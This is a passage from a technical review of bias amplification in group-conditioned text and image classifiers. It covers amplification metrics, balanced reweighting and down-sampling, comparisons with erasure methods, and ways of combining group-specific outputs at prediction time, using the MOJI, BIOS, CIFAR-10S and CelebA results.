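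The gated model's extra parameters don't seem to explain its larger gap. Han and colleagues also enlarged the ungated network to 2,887,202 parameters, 23% more than the gated model has, but its gap was still only 31.4 points and its accuracy 71.7%, both about the same as before.

Network size can affect amplification in other settings. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, very small and very large networks exaggerated the link between group and class more than medium-sized ones did. The researchers suggest that small networks rely on the group because they can't learn harder features, while large ones can learn both and use the group to become more confident. Testing one larger network on MOJI doesn't rule out such an effect, but it makes size an unlikely explanation for a 34-point increase.

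### Correlations that vanish and correlations that persist

On MOJI, relying on dialect is an error because the correlation between dialect and sentiment disappears in the test set. A designer who knows the true odds for each group can correct for this shift after training.

Han and colleagues split the BIOS biographies at random into training, development and test sets, so women are about as rare among surgeons in the test set as in the training set. Gender is therefore statistical evidence about a person's occupation, and a model that uses it correctly will make fewer mistakes overall.

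Conditioning on group can reduce the total number of mistakes while changing who they affect. Suppose MOJI's correlation did persist, and consider 10,000 new tweets with the same mix as the training data. In the calculation above, adding the dialect label to the evidence about sentiment removes about 1,650 errors among the 8,000 tweets that fit their dialect's pattern, but adds about 780 among the 2,000 that don't. Accuracy rises by 9 points overall but falls for people whose tweets are unusual for their group.

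In BIOS, female surgeons are among those people. Suppose a classifier must decide whether someone is a surgeon or belongs to a profession that is half women. Men outnumber women among the surgeons by 85.4 to 14.6, or 5.8 to 1. If the classifier uses gender in the statistically optimal way, a woman's biography must therefore provide almost six times as much evidence (as a ratio of probabilities) as a man's to get the same result.

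The gated model's gap on BIOS nevertheless grew by only 3.2 points. This is probably because most biographies contain clear evidence of the person's occupation, and because the ungated network could already infer gender from many of them.

Whether using a persistent correlation counts as bias is partly a value judgement. Minimizing total errors may be a reasonable goal when sorting an archive of web pages by occupation. In recruitment, pursuing the same goal makes qualified women harder to find because there are already few women in the profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to "compounding injustice", the idea from political philosophy that people have a duty not to harm someone through an action that is informed by an earlier injustice against that person and would make it worse. By this argument, the classifier is unjust if past discrimination helped cause the shortage of female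 surgeons, even if its use of gender is statistically accurate.

A designer can't tell from the training data whether a correlation will persist. The web crawls used to build BIOS ended in 2018. If the share of women among surgeons has changed since then, a model that learned the old share will apply the wrong shift to today's candidates.

### Measuring bias amplification

A model amplifies bias if its predictions are more strongly tied to group than the labels it learned from. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English language learners, measures this as:

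amplification = difference between groups in predictions − difference between groups in labels

Each difference is between the groups' rates of positive decisions. In the study, a model amplifies bias if it wrongly gives high scores more often to native-level speakers and low scores more often to learners.

The result depends on the data used for the comparison. The table applies the formula to the rule that uses the dialect label in the MOJI calculation. Each difference is the percentage-point gap between the dialects in the share of tweets that are happy.

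| Tweets the model classifies | Labels used for comparison | Difference in labels | Difference in predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | Same tweets | 60 | 78 | +18 |
| Balanced test set | Training set | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Balanced test set | Test set | 0 | 59 | +59 |

The rule is the same in all three rows. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) warns that a related measure has this problem, because it can confuse a change between training and test data with bias added by the model. On MOJI, most of the gated model's bias appears to be carried over from the training data rather than added. Its predictions on the test set differed between dialects by at most about 65 points, compared with 60 points in the training labels.

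#### Amplification by the most accurate rule

The +18 in the first row arises even though the rule uses the correct odds for that data, because turning probabilities into decisions exaggerates the majority label's share. In the extreme case where the text contained no information, the most accurate rule would call every tweet in African American English happy, although only 80% are.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derive a formula for this effect when the evidence is normally distributed. Let p be the share of the more common class and D the distance between the classes' average evidence, in standard deviations. The most accurate rule predicts the common class more often than it occurs, by:

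1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

For tweets in African American English, p is 0.8 and D is 1.35, so the excess is 0.09. The rule labels 89% of them happy instead of 80%. It errs by the same amount in the opposite direction for the other dialect, which gives the total of 18 points. Leino and colleagues show that reducing this kind of amplification makes the rule less accurate on the same kind of data.

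Leino and colleagues also describe a kind of bias amplification that a designer can reduce without losing accuracy. When training data are limited, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the label. If most of these features point towards the same class, the model predicts that class too often. In a network that predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive, removing selected features eliminated 95% of the excess. The same problem could affect the gated model, since each group encoder learns from only part of the data, but they didn't test group-specific networks.

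#### What the common measures miss

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) introduced an influential measure of how much more often a group and a label occur together in a model's predictions than in the data. For example, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, describe an image collection in which 67% of the pictures labeled "cooking" show women. If women appear in 90% of the pictures that a model identifies as cooking, the measure is 23 percentage points.

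Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. It can misidentify the direction of a correlation when one group is larger. In their data, men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as associated with men. But there were about 2.5 times as many men as women overall, so men were underrepresented in those images. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a person's gender influencing the object a model predicts and the object influencing the gender it predicts.

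Their replacement measures the two directions separately. For the effect of group on label, it uses:

Δ = P(predicted label | group) − P(true label | group)

A positive Δ counts as amplification if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. Otherwise, its sign is reversed. The overall score is the average over all combinations of group and label. In the first row of the table above, every combination contributes 9 points, so the directional score is 9 rather than 18.

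Wang and Russakovsky stress that an amplification score of zero doesn't make a model fair. A perfectly accurate model always scores zero, even if the labels reflect discrimination. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they found almost no amplification by race but large differences in false positive rates. They also found that scores can vary greatly between training runs, so they recommend reporting confidence intervals.

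The directional measure has another blind spot when group and label are uncorrelated in the comparison data, as in MOJI's test set. The contributions from the two dialects then cancel out, so the rule with a gap of 59 points would score zero. Tokas and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this by training one model to predict the true labels from group and another to predict the classifier's decisions from group. If the quality of these predictions is Ψ_D and Ψ_M, their measure is:

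(Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

The measure ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if group predicts the decisions better than it predicts the labels. Because it is relative, the same increase scores higher when the data were less biased. If Ψ_D is zero, any increase, however small, scores 1.

#### Pooled models can amplify bias too

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines bias amplification differently, by comparing a pooled model with separate models for each group. If error rates differ between groups by 2 points with separate models and by 6 points with a pooled model, the amplification factor is 3. The paper proves for a simplified type of network that this factor can exceed 1 even if the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlations. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights can reduce the amplification.

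In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) conclude that standard training on unequal groups can produce a model that has mostly learned the majority's patterns, and that learning the minority's patterns can take much more training.

Leaving out the group label therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't amplify bias. But we can't detect the problem on MOJI with the definition that Subramonian and colleagues use, because separate models are its standard of comparison. Those models always have a factor of 1, however much they rely on an accidental correlation.

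### Routers can learn the group by themselves

A mixture of experts can have a similar problem without receiving the group label, because its router may learn to send different groups to different experts. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) calls this "routing-induced bias". Hwang trained a network with four experts on CelebA photographs. The router received only image features, but the average weights it gave the experts differed markedly between demographic groups.

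Hwang's remedy, called FAMoE, makes two changes to training. The first gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the number of images with the same combination of label and group. The second rewards the router for spreading its weights g_1 to g_4 across the experts, as measured by their entropy:

H = −(g_1 ln g_1 + g_2 ln g_2 + g_3 ln g_3 + g_4 ln g_4)

Equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.17.

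The table shows the gap in points, followed by accuracy. Hwang averages the gaps over the two classes instead of using a root mean square.

| Task and groups | Ordinary network | Plain mixture of experts | FAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 27.8 / 79.6% | 13.3 / 81.0% | 4.1 / 80.0% |
| Attractive, by age | 16.8 / 79.8% | 22.4 / 81.1% | 8.3 / 79.8% |
| Big nose, by sex | 17.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 84.1% | 4.5 / 80.1% |
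| Big nose, by age | 14.7 / 84.5% | 14.1 / 84.3% | 3.3 / 80.8% |

FAMoE had the smallest gap in every case, although it lost about 4 points of accuracy on the "big nose" task. Almost all of the improvement seems to come from reweighting. For attractiveness and sex, reweighting alone reduced the plain mixture's gap from 13.3 to 4.2 points, and adding the entropy term reduced it only to 4.1.

The evidence that routing itself causes unfair predictions is weaker. Hwang writes that a mixture of experts doesn't improve fairness on its own, but its gap in the table was smaller than the ordinary network's in three of the four cases. The average routing weights show that the router distinguishes between groups, but not how much this affects the predictions. The experts could also use sex or age directly, because they receive the same image features as the router.

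## Which changes to training stop the amplification?

Balanced training stops most of the amplification. It reweights or resamples the training data so that group and label are no longer correlated. In experiments by Han and colleagues, it cut the gated model's gap from 65.2 to 13.8 points on MOJI and from 19.2 to 9.2 points on BIOS. It is less clear whether a balanced gated model is better than a balanced pooled model or a well-tuned erasure method.

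### What to balance

In the formulas below, n is the number of training examples, n_g the number in group g, n_y the number with label y, and n_yg the number in group g with label y. There are K groups and M labels. In ordinary training, every example has a weight of 1.

| What the designer balances | Weight of an example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | n / (K × n_g) | All groups have the same total weight |
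| Groups within each label | n_y / (K × n_yg) | Groups have equal weight within a label, and labels keep their shares |
| Groups and labels jointly | n / (K × M × n_yg) | Every combination has the same total weight |

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses a related weight, n_y × n_g / (n × n_yg). It removes the correlation between group and label without changing the overall share of each group or label. If all groups are equally large, the weighting is the same as balancing groups within each label.

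Nurses and professors show how much the choice matters. The version of BIOS that Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens use in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) has 393,423 biographies, about 46% of them of women. The formulas give these weights:

| Biography | Number | Groups | Groups within each occupation | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 17,236 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Male nurse | 1,735 | 0.93 | 5.47 | 4.05 |
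| Female professor | 53,290 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Male professor | 64,820 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

Balancing only the groups hardly changes anything, and it gives male nurses slightly less weight than before. Balancing within each occupation makes a male nurse count ten times as much as a female one. Joint balancing keeps that ratio but also gives every occupation the same total weight. Professors' share of the weight falls from 30% to 3.6%, which is likely to reduce accuracy on test data where 30% of people are professors.

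Han and colleagues propose a fourth objective, designed for equal opportunity. With two classes, it balances the groups only within the favourable class. In lending, it would reweight the people who repaid their loans and leave the defaulters' weights at 1. With more than two classes, each class counts as the favourable one in turn, so the objective is the same as balancing groups within each label.

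This should narrow the gap because the loss is closely related to the true positive rate. For members of group g with label y, the cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A lower loss usually means the model classifies more of these people correctly. But the objective sums the groups' losses without penalising differences between them. Losses of 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men give the same total as 0.5 for both, so balanced training can leave a gap.

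### How the weights cancel the shift on MOJI

MOJI has two equally common dialects and two equally common sentiments, so balancing within labels and balancing jointly give the same weights. Balancing only the groups would do nothing.

| Combination | Tweets | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English, happy | 40,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 |
| African American English, sad | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
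| Standard American English, happy | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| Standard American English, sad | 40,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 |

Without weights, the gated model learns to add ln 4 to the log-odds of "happy" for African American English and to subtract it for Standard American English. With weights, the shift for African American English becomes:

ln(40,000 / 10,000) + ln(0.625 / 2.5) = 1.39 − 1.39 = 0

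The same happens for the other dialect, with the signs reversed. A tweet whose words are twice as common in sad tweets now has a 33% chance of being happy in either dialect, instead of 67% in one and 11% in the other. The group encoders could still add a constant to the score, but this no longer lowers the loss.

Han and colleagues' formula gives weights of 2.5 and 10, which are four times as large. Multiplying every weight by four rescales the loss but doesn't change the balance, which depends only on the ratio between the weights.

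If the correlation were the only problem, the balanced gated model would have an accuracy of about 75% and no gap, by the same rough calculation that predicted the damage. Its accuracy was 74.9%, but a gap of 13.8 points remained. That gap must have another cause. For example, DeepMoji's output may be less informative about one dialect.

### Reweighting or down-sampling?

Down-sampling also balances the data, by deleting examples from the larger combinations. On MOJI, this leaves 10,000 tweets per combination, or 40,000 in total. Reweighting keeps all 100,000, but the model depends heavily on the 20,000 tweets with large weights. The effective sample size is therefore 64,000, using a formula from survey statistics that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. This fits Han and colleagues' results, in which the reweighted network was more accurate than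 the down-sampled one (74.0% against 71.9%) and had a slightly smaller gap (21.5 points against 23.2).

The results on BIOS were less orderly. The ordinary network, trained on 257,000 biographies, had an accuracy of 82.3 per cent and a gap of 16.0 points. Each cell in the last two columns gives the accuracy in per cent, then the gap in points.

| What they balanced | Biographies left after down-sampling | Reweighting | Down-sampling |
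|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 237,000 | 82.3 / 15.6 | 82.1 / 15.9 |
| Groups within each occupation | 37,000 | 75.7 / 13.9 | 79.4 / 9.7 |
| Jointly | 5,000 | 74.7 / 7.4 | 66.1 / 10.9 |

The cut to 37,000 biographies removes more data than is needed to equalize the numbers of women and men. Pairing every female professor in the training set with a male one would keep about 69,000 professors alone. The published size is consistent with a stricter rule that also preserves each occupation's share of the data. Under that rule, the occupation with the greatest gender imbalance limits how much of the dataset can stay. If one gender makes up about 7% of that occupation, only about 14% of the whole dataset can stay. Joint down-sampling removes even more, because it cuts each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender to the size of the smallest, about 90 biographies.

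It is odd that a network trained on 37,000 biographies should beat one that used all 257,000 with equivalent weights. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the comparison and got the opposite result:

| Method | BIOS | Average F1 over occupations | MOJI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.0 / 16.4 | 73.8 | 72.3 / 38.1 |
| Reweighting | 80.1 / 7.1 | 71.7 | 75.5 / 11.4 |
| Down-sampling | 79.2 / 8.4 | 68.1 | 75.4 / 10.4 |

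Their weights are mathematically the same as Han and colleagues', so the difference must come from the rest of the training setup. One candidate is the learning rate. Han and colleagues' search chose 0.00003 for the reweighted network on BIOS, a hundredth of the rate for the ordinary one. With the better-trained version, reweighting more than halves the gap on BIOS and lowers accuracy by less than a point.

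Down-sampling lowered the average in the F1 column by 5.7 points, a loss that can't be seen from accuracy alone. F1 combines the share of an occupation's members that the model recognises with the share of its predictions of that occupation that are right, and the average counts rare and common occupations equally. The loss is probably due to rare occupations having few examples even before down-sampling removes some.

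Eshuijs and colleagues also confirmed that joint weights hurt accuracy on BIOS. These weights produced the smallest gap, 6.1 points, but reduced accuracy to 72.1%. Two simpler schemes did nearly as well as balancing within occupations. Raising the weight of the rarer gender and leaving the other at 1 gave 79.8% accuracy and a 6.9-point gap, while lowering the weight of the more common gender gave 79.3% accuracy and a 7.9-point gap. All these schemes use the same ratio of women's to men's weights within an occupation and differ only in how much weight they give the occupation as a whole.

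### Gated, balanced and erased models compared

Han and colleagues compared balanced training with three erasure methods. One of them, "diverse adversaries", trains the encoder against several discriminators and penalises the discriminators for relying on the same information. In the table, "balanced" means reweighting on MOJI and down-sampling on BIOS.

| Method | MOJI | BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.6 / 31.0 | 82.3 / 16.0 |
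| Iterative nullspace projection | 68.5 / 33.8 | 70.5 / 6.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.3 / 22.2 | 81.1 / 12.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 / 18.5 | 81.1 / 12.6 |
| Balanced | 74.0 / 21.5 | 79.4 / 9.7 |
| Balanced and gated | 74.9 / 13.8 | 79.4 / 9.2 |

On MOJI, the balanced gated model had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap. The extra parameters don't explain this, because a balanced network with 2,887,202 parameters but no gates had a gap of 20.9 points and an accuracy of 73.9%. Reweighting the gated model added roughly a tenth to training time, while diverse adversaries took 109 times as long to train on MOJI as the ordinary network, about an hour instead of 35 seconds.

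On BIOS, gating added almost nothing. Its 0.5-point improvement is smaller than the variation between training runs of the balanced network. Eshuijs and colleagues found the same when they gave their reweighted network each person's gender as an extra input, which changed its result from 80.1 / 7.1 to 80.2 / 7.2.

This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' experiment on BIOS, in which separate classifiers for women and men made almost no difference. Group-specific parts may have more to learn on MOJI, because the two dialects differ in vocabulary and spelling.

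Balancing and erasure can also be combined. Nullspace projection on top of a reweighted network had the smallest gap of any method on BIOS, 5.6 points, but its accuracy was only 73.6%. Whether that is a good result depends on how much accuracy a designer will give up. A common yardstick is the distance to a perfect model with 100% accuracy and no gap:

distance = √((100 − accuracy)² + gap²)

By this measure, the combination (27.0) is worse than the ordinary network (23.9), and the balanced gated model (22.6) is slightly better than both. The formula gives a point of accuracy and a point of gap equal weight, but the gap may matter more to a recruiter who mainly wants to avoid passing over women in male-dominated jobs.

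### Does the advantage survive better tuning?

Han and colleagues acknowledge that two of the erasure methods, nullspace projection and diverse adversaries, do better with more effort spent on choosing their settings. In the *fairlib* paper, Han, Baldwin, Cohn and three co-authors ran the methods again with more systematic tuning:

| Method | MOJI | BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.3 / 38.8 | 82.3 / 14.9 |
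| Iterative nullspace projection | 73.3 / 14.4 | 82.3 / 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 / 10.7 | 81.7 / 9.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 | 81.9 / 9.4 |
| Balanced | 75.4 / 12.3 | 83.8 / 9.5 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 / 9.5 | 82.2 / 10.5 |

Nullspace projection improved the most, with its gap on MOJI falling from 33.8 points to 14.4. Adversarial training now had a smaller gap than balanced training on MOJI. On BIOS, its gap was similar but its accuracy was lower. FairBatch is a form of balanced training that keeps adjusting how often it samples each combination, based on which group currently has the higher loss. This may explain why it left a smaller gap than fixed balancing on MOJI, where removing the correlation isn't enough.

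The table has no gated model, but *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for one with balanced training, which scored 76.2 / 9.9 on MOJI and 83.7 / 9.6 on BIOS. If the setups are comparable, gating still narrows the gap on MOJI, but only by about 2 points instead of 8, and it again makes no difference on BIOS.

Leteno and colleagues also tested the methods on BIOS with a newer encoder built on the language model Mistral-7B. Their own method trains the classifier's representation to be statistically independent of the one in a second network that predicts gender.

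| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Gated | 85.3% | 16.5 |
| Balanced and gated | 84.4% | 7.3 |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 9.7 |
| Adversarial training, balanced | 84.3% | 8.6 |
| Leteno and colleagues' method | 85.2% | 10.0 |

The pattern from 2022 reappears with the better encoder. Gating alone widened the gap, while gating with balancing produced the smallest gap of any model and lowered accuracy by about a point. But Leteno and colleagues didn't train a balanced network without gates, so the result doesn't show how much the gates contributed. The earlier BIOS experiments suggest that most of the reduction came from balancing.

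A second classifier could recover gender from the balanced gated model's representation 99.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for balanced adversarial training. The gated model had the smallest gap even though it did almost nothing to hide gender. This supports conditioning as far as error rates are concerned, although it doesn't help someone who wants to keep gender private.

Other comparisons favour erasure. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) reports that, on a balanced version of BIOS-2 (a simplified form of the dataset), diverse adversaries had a gap of 2.0 points and an accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 4.1 points and 92.6% for balanced training. Together, the studies give good evidence that balancing stops the gated model's amplification, but only weak evidence that the balanced model is better than other well-tuned methods.

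### Skewing the data against the stereotype

Balanced networks still had a gap on MOJI, so Han and colleagues went past equal proportions. They reweighted or down-sampled the training data so that only 40% of the tweets in African American English were happy, compared with 80% in the original data and 50% after ordinary balancing. The ungated network's gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 points with reweighting and from 23.2 to 11.8 with down-sampling, while accuracy changed by at most half a point.

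The model of evidence and shifts used for the original skew also accounts for the size of this effect. A share of 40% corresponds to a shift of ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 for African American English. An ungated network that infers the dialect correctly for 85% of tweets learns a smaller shift of −0.28, which moves the gap by about 9 points in the opposite direction, close to the observed changes of 10 and 11 points. The skewed data therefore seem to offset a bias that remained after balancing, probably from DeepMoji.

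The gated model didn't benefit, probably because it receives the dialect label and can learn the full shift of −0.41. By the same calculation, that shift would create a 19-point gap against African American English in happy tweets. An ungated network may need training data skewed in the opposite direction because it can't easily correct each dialect's scores separately. A gated model can learn that correction from balanced data, so skewing the data only teaches it a new error.

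The experiment was preliminary. Han and colleagues chose the 40% skew because it gave the best results on the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new data. A designer would have to choose the skew using separate validation data.

Eshuijs and colleagues observed over-correction even with ordinary balancing weights when they used LinUCB, a reinforcement learning algorithm that fits a separate linear model for each occupation. Before reweighting, LinUCB recognised women better than men in mostly female jobs such as nursing. Afterwards the pattern reversed, and it did worse for the majority gender in each job. The overall gap fell only from 15.5 to 12.2 points, and accuracy dropped by 3.8 points. A root mean square does not show such reversals, so designers also need to check the sign of the gap in each occupation.

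### What balancing can't fix

All these weights depend on the labels being right. Suppose a company has promoted men after five years of experience and women only after ten. Balancing makes promotion equally common among the women and men in the training data, but every promoted woman still has at least ten years of experience. A gated model can learn both thresholds exactly. Its gap would be zero when measured against the company's decisions, because a woman with seven years doesn't count as someone who should have been promoted. A group-blind model that sees only experience would at least have to apply the same threshold to everybody.

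Balancing one attribute also leaves correlations with other attributes in place. Schrouff and colleagues showed this with a network that sorted images of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. A strip of red or blue noise in the images was strongly correlated with the answer. Ordinary training gave 71.7% accuracy on data without the correlation, and 38.0% for the worst combination of colour and answer. Joint balancing raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. But when the images also contained a green cross whose position was correlated with the answer, balancing by colour alone left accuracy at 64.7% overall and 55.5% for the worst combination. Similarly, balancing women and men within each occupation doesn't balance their ages or countries.

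A designer could balance several attributes together, but the groups soon become very small. In their work on adversarial training, Han and colleagues divided BIOS by gender and economic status, which they took from the country where each person is based. Only two (0.9%) of the 221 rappers in that training set were women from less wealthy countries. Balancing within occupations would give each of them a weight of about 28, so the model could lower its loss by memorising two biographies. Joint down-sampling would leave two people in each of the 112 combinations of occupation, gender and economic status, or 224 of the original 72,578 people.

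Reweighting cannot add variety to a group with few examples. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 networks on digit images and census records while making one group rarer, down to 0.1% of the images. As the group shrank, the networks became less accurate for it and less fair, even when they were trained with methods for reducing bias. These methods were mostly adversarial, but a shortage of examples is at least as serious for reweighting, because the weights depend on those examples.

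Finally, balancing requires group labels for the training data. Only 28% of the BIOS biographies have labels for both gender and economic status, so a designer would have to discard the rest, leave them unbalanced or estimate the missing labels. Leteno and colleagues trained a gender detector on 1% of the BIOS training set, and it was 99% accurate. Detectors trained on artificial texts from other sources were almost as accurate, and the researchers' method worked about as well with these detectors. But when they removed gendered words from one of those sources, the detector's average accuracy fell to 75%, and the final classifier's gap rose from 11.1 to 13.2 points. Gender is easy to detect in biographies because pronouns usually reveal it, but few texts reveal as much about a person's race, religion or disability.

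## How should group-specific parts be used at prediction time?

Activating only the part for the person's own group seems to work well after balanced training. But if the training data contain a spurious correlation between group and label, combining the parts for all groups often gives better predictions. Combining them also removes the need to know the person's group.

### Adding up the outputs for every group

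Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared the two approaches on images where being in colour or greyscale stands in for group membership. They started with the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are split equally among ten classes. They converted 95% of the images to greyscale in five classes and 5% in the other five, so each class has 4,750 training images of one kind and 250 of the other. The test set contains every photograph in both versions, so colour is unrelated to class there.

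An ordinary network trained on this dataset, CIFAR-10S, was 89.0% accurate on the colour test images. A network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0% on the same test. The ordinary network had more information, but it had learned to guess the mostly coloured classes whenever an image was in colour.

The researchers then trained a network with one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each group. Each training image updated only the encoder and its own group's layer.

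| Method | Accuracy on colour and greyscale images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.5% |
| Oversampling, which repeats rare combinations | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 83.8% and 84.1% |
| Separate output layers, using the image's own | 88.9% |
| Separate output layers, summing both | 92.0% |

Choosing the correct layer hardly helped, while summing both layers improved accuracy by 3.5 points. Adversarial training did worst. It made colour harder to detect in the representation but also made the network confuse the classes. Even in a network trained only on colour images, a linear classifier could use the representation to tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. The features that identify objects therefore seem to reveal colour as well, which would explain why hiding colour makes the classes harder to tell apart.

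### Why the sum does better

Each output layer gives every class a score, which the network converts into a probability. We can think of the score as the evidence in the image plus the logarithm of the class's share of that layer's training data. A mostly coloured class makes up 19% of the colour images (4,750 of 25,000) and 1% of the greyscale ones. For a mostly greyscale class, the shares are reversed. If both layers weigh the evidence in the same way, the sums are:

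mostly coloured class: 2 × evidence + ln 0.19 + ln 0.01

mostly greyscale class: 2 × evidence + ln 0.01 + ln 0.19

The shares now add the same amount to every class, so they no longer affect the decision. They cancel exactly only because all ten classes are equally skewed. A class with equal numbers of colour and greyscale images would have a share of 10% in both layers, which would raise its summed score by 1.66 relative to the other classes, whatever the image showed.

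The sum also makes better use of scarce data. For five of the classes, each layer was trained on only 250 examples per class, while the other layer was trained on 4,750. The single layer scored 88.9% even after Wang and colleagues corrected it for the class shares, so the shortage of examples more likely explains its poor result.

Because the layers are linear and share an encoder, summing them is equivalent to using one layer with their average weights. A designer could merge them after training into an ordinary group-blind network.

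But averaging also removes real differences between groups. In the earlier surgeon example, the word "women" had a total weight of 0 for women and −2 for men. The averaged model would give it a weight of −1 for everybody, which is wrong for both groups. Averaging loses little on CIFAR-10S, because a cat has the same shape in colour and in greyscale.

### Correcting for the training mix

Prior-shift correction adjusts a model's probabilities after training, when the mix of groups and labels will be different in use. For a label y, a group g and an input x, it computes:

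P_use(y, g | x) ∝ P_train(y, g | x) × P_use(y, g) / P_train(y, g)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. P_train(y, g) is the share of the training data with that label and group, and P_use(y, g) is the share expected in use.

In the MOJI example, the tweet's words are twice as common in sad tweets as in happy ones. If the tweet is in African American English, the gated model gives it a 67% chance of being happy. Happy tweets in this dialect make up 40% of the training data and sad ones 10%, while each combination of dialect and sentiment makes up 25% of the test data. The correction multiplies 0.67 by 0.25/0.40 and 0.33 by 0.25/0.10, giving 0.42 and 0.83. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 33% chance that the tweet is happy. For the same words in Standard American English, the correction raises the probability from 11% to 33%.

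In this simple model, the correction gives the same answer as balanced training, without retraining. It works only if the model's probabilities are accurate and examples with the same label and group have the same distribution in training and in use. The designer must also know the future mix of labels and groups or choose a target mix. If the correlation will persist and the designer wants to use it, P_use equals P_train and the correction changes nothing.

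Wang and colleagues tested the correction on a network with 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and colour. Adding the two probabilities for each class gave 87.3% accuracy without the correction and 90.3% with it. An ensemble of five ordinary networks, with five times as many parameters, reached 90.0%. Summing separate output layers gave the highest accuracy, 92.0%. The researchers suggest that the 20-output network is less accurate because it must also learn to distinguish a coloured cat from a grey one, which is unnecessary for the task.

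### Results on photographs of faces

CelebA provides a more realistic test, with gender as the group. The researchers trained networks to recognise the other 39 attributes and tested them on 34 of these. On average, 80% of the people with an attribute were the same gender. The researchers measured mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. They weighted the test photographs so that women and men with each attribute counted equally.

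| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9 |
| Separate output layers, using the person's own | 73.8 |
| Ordinary network | 74.7 |
| Separate output layers, summing probabilities | 76.0 |
| Separate output layers, summing scores | 76.3 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 |

Using the layer for the person's gender was again worse than summing, and this time also worse than having no separate layers. Summing beat the ordinary network on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute where at least 80% of the people who had it were of one gender.

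Oversampling, a form of balanced training, did best here but not on CIFAR-10S. It repeats rare examples, which the network may memorise. When Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale images with photographs from ImageNet, oversampling scored 78.6%, the ordinary network 79.4% and the summed layers 83.5%. Oversampling therefore seems better suited to large datasets with moderate skew and similar groups, and summing layers to data with few examples of some combinations.

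A model scores better on both tests by ignoring the correlation, so they don't show that summing would reduce total errors where the correlation persists.

### Soft averaging in the gated model

Han and colleagues use a similar idea when a person's group is unknown. They calculate the prediction for each possible group and take a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ_g p(g) × p(y | g, x)

The weight p(g) is the same for everyone, for example one half for each of two groups. To get the most accurate probability under the training mix, we would instead use p(g | x), the probability of the group given the person's own text. But this would let the text reveal the group and bring back the spurious correlation. The same tweet shows the difference:

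| Calculation | Probability of "happy" |
|---|---|
| African American English encoder only | 67% |
| Standard American English encoder only | 11% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 39% |
| Average of the two scores (log-odds) | 33% |
| Average weighted by inferred dialect (85% likely to be African American English) | 58% |

The correct answer for balanced data is 33%. Averaging the scores recovers it exactly because the two shifts, +ln 4 and −ln 4, cancel.

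In practice, Han and colleagues average the group encoders' outputs before the classifier, rather than running the whole model once per group. They do this by replacing the one-hot label, such as (1, 0), with equal weights, (0.5, 0.5). They call this "soft averaging" and describe it as an approximation to the formula. The parameter count of the MOJI model implies that its final classifier is linear, so averaging the encoders' outputs is the same as averaging the scores. With two groups, two classes and equal weights, this always gives the same decision as averaging the probabilities.

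The table compares ways of using the group encoders. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, then the gap in points.

| Model | MOJI | BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.6 / 31.0 | 82.3 / 16.0 |
| Gated, own group's encoder | 64.8 / 65.2 | 82.4 / 19.2 |
| Gated, equal weights | 72.7 / 30.2 | 80.8 / 11.6 |
| Gated, tuned weights | 73.5 / 7.1 | 80.5 / 11.1 |
| Gated with balanced training, own group's encoder | 74.9 / 13.8 | 79.4 / 9.2 |

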